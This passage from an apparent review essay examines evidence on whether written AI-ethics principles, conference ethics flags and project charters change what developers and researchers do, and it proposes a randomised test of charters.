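Reviewers at another large conference, ICLR, can flag a paper for ethical concerns. Nishi and colleagues studied what happened to flagged papers after rejection or withdrawal. They found 2,498 flagged submissions, traced 446 that later appeared elsewhere in a new version, and compared the two versions of each paper by hand.

In 217 cases, the authors had changed nothing related to the concern. In another 153, they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a paragraph on limitations. They had changed their methods or procedures in only 76 cases (17%), for instance by removing personal identifiers or obtaining consent. The researchers read 25 cases more closely and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions once the paper had failed.

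The 17% could overestimate the flags' effect, since some authors may have made these changes for other reasons and the study had no comparison group of similar papers without flags. It could also be an underestimate, because the study left out projects that authors abandoned over a flag and papers that the conference accepted after their authors had dealt with one. Only three of the 25 authors the researchers invited agreed to an interview.

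Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors disclose earlier flags when they resubmit a paper, and that conferences review the ethics of a project before the main work begins. The second proposal resembles the Stanford programme, but would be harder to run because conferences do not control the funding.

### What staff inside companies report

Interviews can show why a principle doesn't affect developers' work. Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs, mostly in the United States, Britain and Canada. Product managers decide much of what a software team does each day, and engineers and ethics staff in earlier studies said they had to persuade product managers before anything changed.

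The managers said they had less power than this suggests and saw themselves as upholding standards that senior leaders had set. In the survey, 77% said it was unclear what responsible use of AI looked like, and 37% complained of a lack of incentives. One interviewee assumed that colleagues had already approved the tools he used. Another pointed out that promotions depended on releasing products, so a manager who delayed one for ethical reasons could damage her career.

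People whose companies had principles for responsible AI were more likely to report each of the eight practices in the survey. The odds ratios ranged from 1.83 for protecting data to 7.06 for taking ethics training. Smith and colleagues describe these as increases in likelihood, which overstates the differences. If 20% of staff at companies without principles take the training, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 7.06 gives odds of about 1.77 at companies with principles, which means 64% of staff there would take it, about three times the share at companies without them.

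Even this smaller difference does not show that the principles caused the training. A company whose leaders care about ethics will probably both publish principles and pay for courses. The answers were also self-reported, and taking a course does not necessarily lead someone to build a safer product. Only 14% of respondents said they had deliberately tried to make a system misbehave, which requires more resources than most of the other practices.

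*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Studies from before 2023 often found that staff had never tested a system for fairness, or did so only because one colleague cared about it. More recent studies describe regular procedures, specialist jobs and, in a few companies, performance targets for good documentation. In several studies, staff said they first realised the subject mattered when their employer introduced a policy on it.

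A review of 161 studies offers the best evidence that company principles can have some influence over time, but new laws, public scandals and customer demands arrived in the same years. Staff who know about a principle often lack the training or support to act on it. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. The studies rely heavily on what people say about their own employers; 106 used interviews, and only two included a controlled experiment.

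*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is one of the few studies in which researchers watched people work. The researchers attended meetings at one technology organisation in 2023 because they planned to improve its templates and checklists for responsible AI. They concluded that better forms would not solve the main problem: many staff did not think the process applied to them and resisted using it. The study covers only one organisation, but it suggests that people who already care about responsible AI will use a voluntary document while others ignore it. A small project whose members write the charter together may have less of this problem, at least until new people join.

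Some developers now write principles for software to follow. Gao and Banyongrakkul (2026), in *Ethics by Configuration*, examined 40,079 instruction files for AI coding agents, which are programs that write and change code, and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of them. Most of these statements concerned developers and others involved in the project, with less attention to the public. An agent reads its instructions every time it runs, whereas a colleague may not reread a charter, but the study did not test whether the agents followed their instructions.

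### Comparing the demands

| What people had to do | When | What researchers measured | Comparison group | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a code (McNamara and colleagues) | Before imaginary decisions | Stated choices | Yes, at random | No large effect |
| Read a reminder (Cowgill and colleagues) | Before writing a program | The program's predictions | Yes, at random | Better accuracy, with little effect on bias |
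| Write a statement (NeurIPS, 2020) | After the research | The text | No | People will write one; no evidence of changed research |
| Write a statement and answer to a panel (Bernstein and colleagues) | Before funding | Researchers' own accounts | No | Some projects probably changed |
| Answer to conference reviewers (Nishi and colleagues) | After the research | Two versions of each paper | No | Most changes were to wording, if there were any |

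The studies don't establish that more demanding procedures achieve more, because they also differ in timing and funding. Stanford's researchers answered questions early and needed the panel's approval to get their money, while researchers submitting to ICLR had finished their experiments and could take the paper elsewhere. These differences may explain more than the presence of a reviewer does.

The Stanford and ICLR results are also closer than they look. The 58% at Stanford is the share of people who felt some influence, whereas the 17% at ICLR is the share of papers with visible changes. A fairer Stanford figure is 27%, the share of interviewed projects (four of 15) whose researchers could name a change, though this is also self-reported.

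None of the studies tested the combination of features found in a project charter. The team writes the charter early, as at Stanford, but usually has no panel to satisfy and no money at stake. The experiments on reading suggest that a member who joins later and is only given the text will not behave very differently. The Stanford interviews give some reason to hope that writing a charter helps the people who write it, but it is unclear how much of the benefit would remain without the panel.

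Research from 2025 and 2026 changes this assessment only a little. It gives better evidence that companies have made ethics work more routine, and that criticism at the end of a research project seldom changes the work. It includes no controlled test of whether writing down a team's values changes the dataset or model it builds.

### A direct test of charters

Research funders could test whether written principles change what developers do by randomly assigning new AI projects to four groups. The first would follow the usual procedure, the second would read an existing charter, the third would write its own, and the fourth would write its own and answer to an outside panel. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether writing a charter affects developers more than reading one, and comparing the third and fourth would show what the panel adds. The funders should put all of a laboratory's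 projects in the same group, because colleagues in different groups would talk to each other.

Every team would submit a plan for its data, tests and release before learning which group it was in. A year or two later, assessors who did not know the teams' groups would compare each plan with what the team had done. They would look for changes that required a sacrifice, such as giving up a useful source of data or delaying a release, and would not count a longer section on ethics in the final paper.

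If 20% of projects made such a change under the usual procedure and 40% did so after writing a charter, the funders' test would need about 80 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That makes at least 320 projects, about twice as many as Stanford had reviewed by November 2024.

A cheaper version could borrow the method of Cowgill and colleagues. Researchers would give every team the same collection of web pages, with a thousand invented names and addresses hidden in them, and ask for a dataset that others could use to train a model. They could then count how many of the invented details remained. A difference between, say, 100 for teams that wrote charters and 400 for the others would not depend on the teams' own accounts. This version would take just weeks, but it would cover only privacy, and such a short task would do little to test anyone's commitment.

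Neither version would show whether charters help critics outside the team, because most outsiders learn about a project only after its release. To study this, the funders could publish a random half of the charters and keep the rest private for two years. They could then compare how many specific complaints each project received and how many led the team to change something.
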